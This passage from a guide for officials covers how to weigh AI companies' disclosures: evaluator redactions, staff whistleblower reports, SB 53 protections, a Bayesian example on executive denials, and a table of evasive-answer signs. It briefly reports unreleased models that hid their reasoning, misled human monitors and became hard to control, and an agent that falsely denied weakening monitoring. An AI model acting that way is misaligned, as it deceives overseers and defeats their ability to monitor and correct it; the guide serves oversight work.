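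Anthropic gave METR deeper access but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. His reason is plausible, since the same risk makes executives cautious in meetings. The redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement, but an official could ask to see the missing evidence in confidence.

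Officials can at least ask evaluators to state whether any redactions mattered to their conclusions, so that readers know whether a blacked-out paragraph hides a trade secret or the main reason for a finding. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It said that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

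Evaluators can also notice models that an executive's answer left out. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily, and said it had no plans to release it. METR's November report listed two more models, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic had finished training Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The company then released a variant of Model 3 as Mythos 5.2. The August statement was true, but someone who heard it could easily have concluded that nothing stronger was coming in the autumn.

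Preparing evidence for an outsider can also improve a company's own knowledge. Anthropic found its first three hacking incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what its models had done). In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that this search had missed, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. An executive could have honestly said "three" in July, so it helps to ask how and how much a company searched before relying on its count.

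An evaluator's criticism can also lead a company to correct its account. In May, METR judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and published both its original review and an updated one, with a list of the differences. Officials should also keep the first version of any answer, because they may learn more from the changes than from the final text.

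Most companies have not had comparable scrutiny. CAISI tests what models can do, but the outside auditors promised under the September 2026 accord have not been hired yet and are due to be hired by the end of December.

### Listen to staff

Employees may know about an internal model that executives haven't mentioned or haven't heard about. In late November 2026, Axios cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about models more powerful than any available to the public. Some of these models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. In some tests, they had become difficult or even impossible to control, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*.

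Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reported that some sources thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold models back even when this was costly, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

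An official can't do much with this report alone. Two dozen people could each have seen a different test, or most could have heard about the same alarming one. Readers don't know which models were involved, when the tests took place or how often the models misbehaved. Worried employees are also more likely to call a reporter than contented ones. Still, OpenAI had admitted in October that one of its agents falsely denied weakening the company's monitoring, so the general description is believable.

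An official can best use an anonymous account by turning it into a question that the company can answer with records, such as "In which tests has an internal model given a misleading account of its reasoning, and when did you first see it?" The official shouldn't ask who talked to the press, because this would discourage others from coming forward.

Named accounts are easier to weigh. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in autumn 2026, so we know roughly what he could see. Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* as saying that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". But that is a judgement about culture, and an official can't learn from it what OpenAI's next model can do. A legislator could invite Robinson to explain which results the safety reports left out, if his confidentiality obligations allow it.

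Helen Toner served on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she told a Senate subcommittee that AI companies' scientists and engineers regarded human-level AI as "an entirely serious goal", though outsiders often treated it as science fiction or marketing. She said many of these scientists and engineers expected it within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. She also argued that without independent audits, lawmakers have to rely on what companies choose to disclose about their own safety.

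Toner had voted to remove Altman and then lost her seat when he returned, so she wasn't a neutral witness. But her claim about what insiders believed didn't depend on that dispute, and the companies' progress since then makes it look right. The one-to-three-year estimate doesn't run out until September 2027. It would be hard to judge even then, because she attributed it to "some" people and noted that experts disagree about what would count.

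She asked Congress to give AI employees clear legal channels for safety concerns that whistleblower law didn't cover. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and a company can train a dangerous model without breaking any law. William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, also testified at the hearing, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024).

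California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. Since January 2026 it has barred developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their managers. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company and update them each month on its response. But the law mainly covers people whose job is to deal with serious safety incidents, so an engineer who happens to see a startling result may not qualify. It also doesn't protect employees who talk to journalists. Officials can ask companies whether their employment contracts let all staff speak to regulators, and can publish the address of an office that will take reports.

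### How much is a reassuring answer worth?

Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's models will make a large jump in hacking ability within six months, and an executive says the company expects no such jump. Suppose also that executives say this 95% of the time when no jump is coming and 60% of the time when one is. They might deny a coming jump because they are hiding it or don't know about it.

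Imagine 1,000 meetings like this. A jump is coming in 300 of them, and in 180 of those the executive says it isn't. No jump is coming in the other 700, and the executive correctly says so in 665. The official therefore hears "none expected" 845 times, and a jump follows in 180 of those cases, so the answer lowers the official's estimate from 30% to about 21%.

If d is the share of executives who deny a jump that is really coming, the general formula is:

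chance of a jump = 0.3d ÷ (0.3d + 0.665).

A better-framed meeting might cut d from 60% to 30%. The same answer would then lower the chance to about 12%. An official who plans to speed up security repairs at hospitals if the chance is above 15% would do so after the first meeting but not after the second.

But the official can't see d. A pleasant meeting doesn't reveal it, because an executive who is hiding a jump has every reason to be pleasant. If the official assumes d is 30% when it is still 60%, they will put the risk at 12% instead of 21%, and the hospitals will have to wait. An official who thinks the two figures are equally likely should use 45%, which puts the risk at about 17%, still enough to start the repairs.

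Better framing also can't get executives to reveal what they don't know. Suppose that in 40 of every 100 cases where a jump is coming, the company hasn't yet seen any sign of it. Even if executives were perfectly honest, d would still be 40% and the chance of a jump about 15%. To lower that chance to 12%, the company would have to test its models earlier or more thoroughly.

A record of executives' earlier answers, compared with what happened next, could justify a lower d. If they had denied only three of the last ten jumps, that would be encouraging, but even if d were still 60%, three or fewer denials would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Large jumps are rare, so an official might need years to collect ten from one company. Pooling records from several companies would be faster, but it could hide one dishonest firm among several honest ones. Direct evidence about the current case,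 such as partial test results or an evaluator's access to the model, is quicker to get and could show whether this particular denial is credible.

An admission changes the official's estimate far more than a denial does. If the executive says a jump is coming, the estimate rises from 30% to about 77%, because executives rarely say this when it isn't true. An admission would be weaker evidence if they had something to gain from exaggerating.

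### Signs of a guarded answer

All of these signs can have innocent explanations, so they are reasons to ask again rather than evidence of dishonesty.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| The executive talks only about models the company plans to release | Staff train many experimental models that never become products | "What is the best result from any model you have trained, including ones you won't release?" |
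| "We've seen no evidence of that" | The company looked hard and found nothing | "Which tests did you run, on what date, and how many attempts did the model get?" |
| The executive gives a count without explaining the search | The search covered everything | "How many records did you check, and which ones did you leave out?" |
| An explanation arrives before the facts | The cause really is simple | "Could an outside evaluator read the full transcripts?" |
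| The company tells officials that something "could" happen but tells investors that it has | Different lawyers wrote the two documents | "Has this happened already? If so, when, and with which model?" |
| The answer repeats a press release word for word | Lawyers have approved that wording | "Can you give an example that isn't in the announcement?" |
| A figure compares the new model with an unnamed earlier one | The comparison seemed obvious to the speaker | "Which model is that, and how does the new one compare with your best internal model?" |
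| The company removes evidence from an evaluator's report | The details would help rivals | "Did the evaluator's conclusions depend on it, and can we read it in confidence?" |
| The executive doesn't know and nobody follows up | The result is only a few days old | "Who ran the test, and can they write to us by Friday?" |
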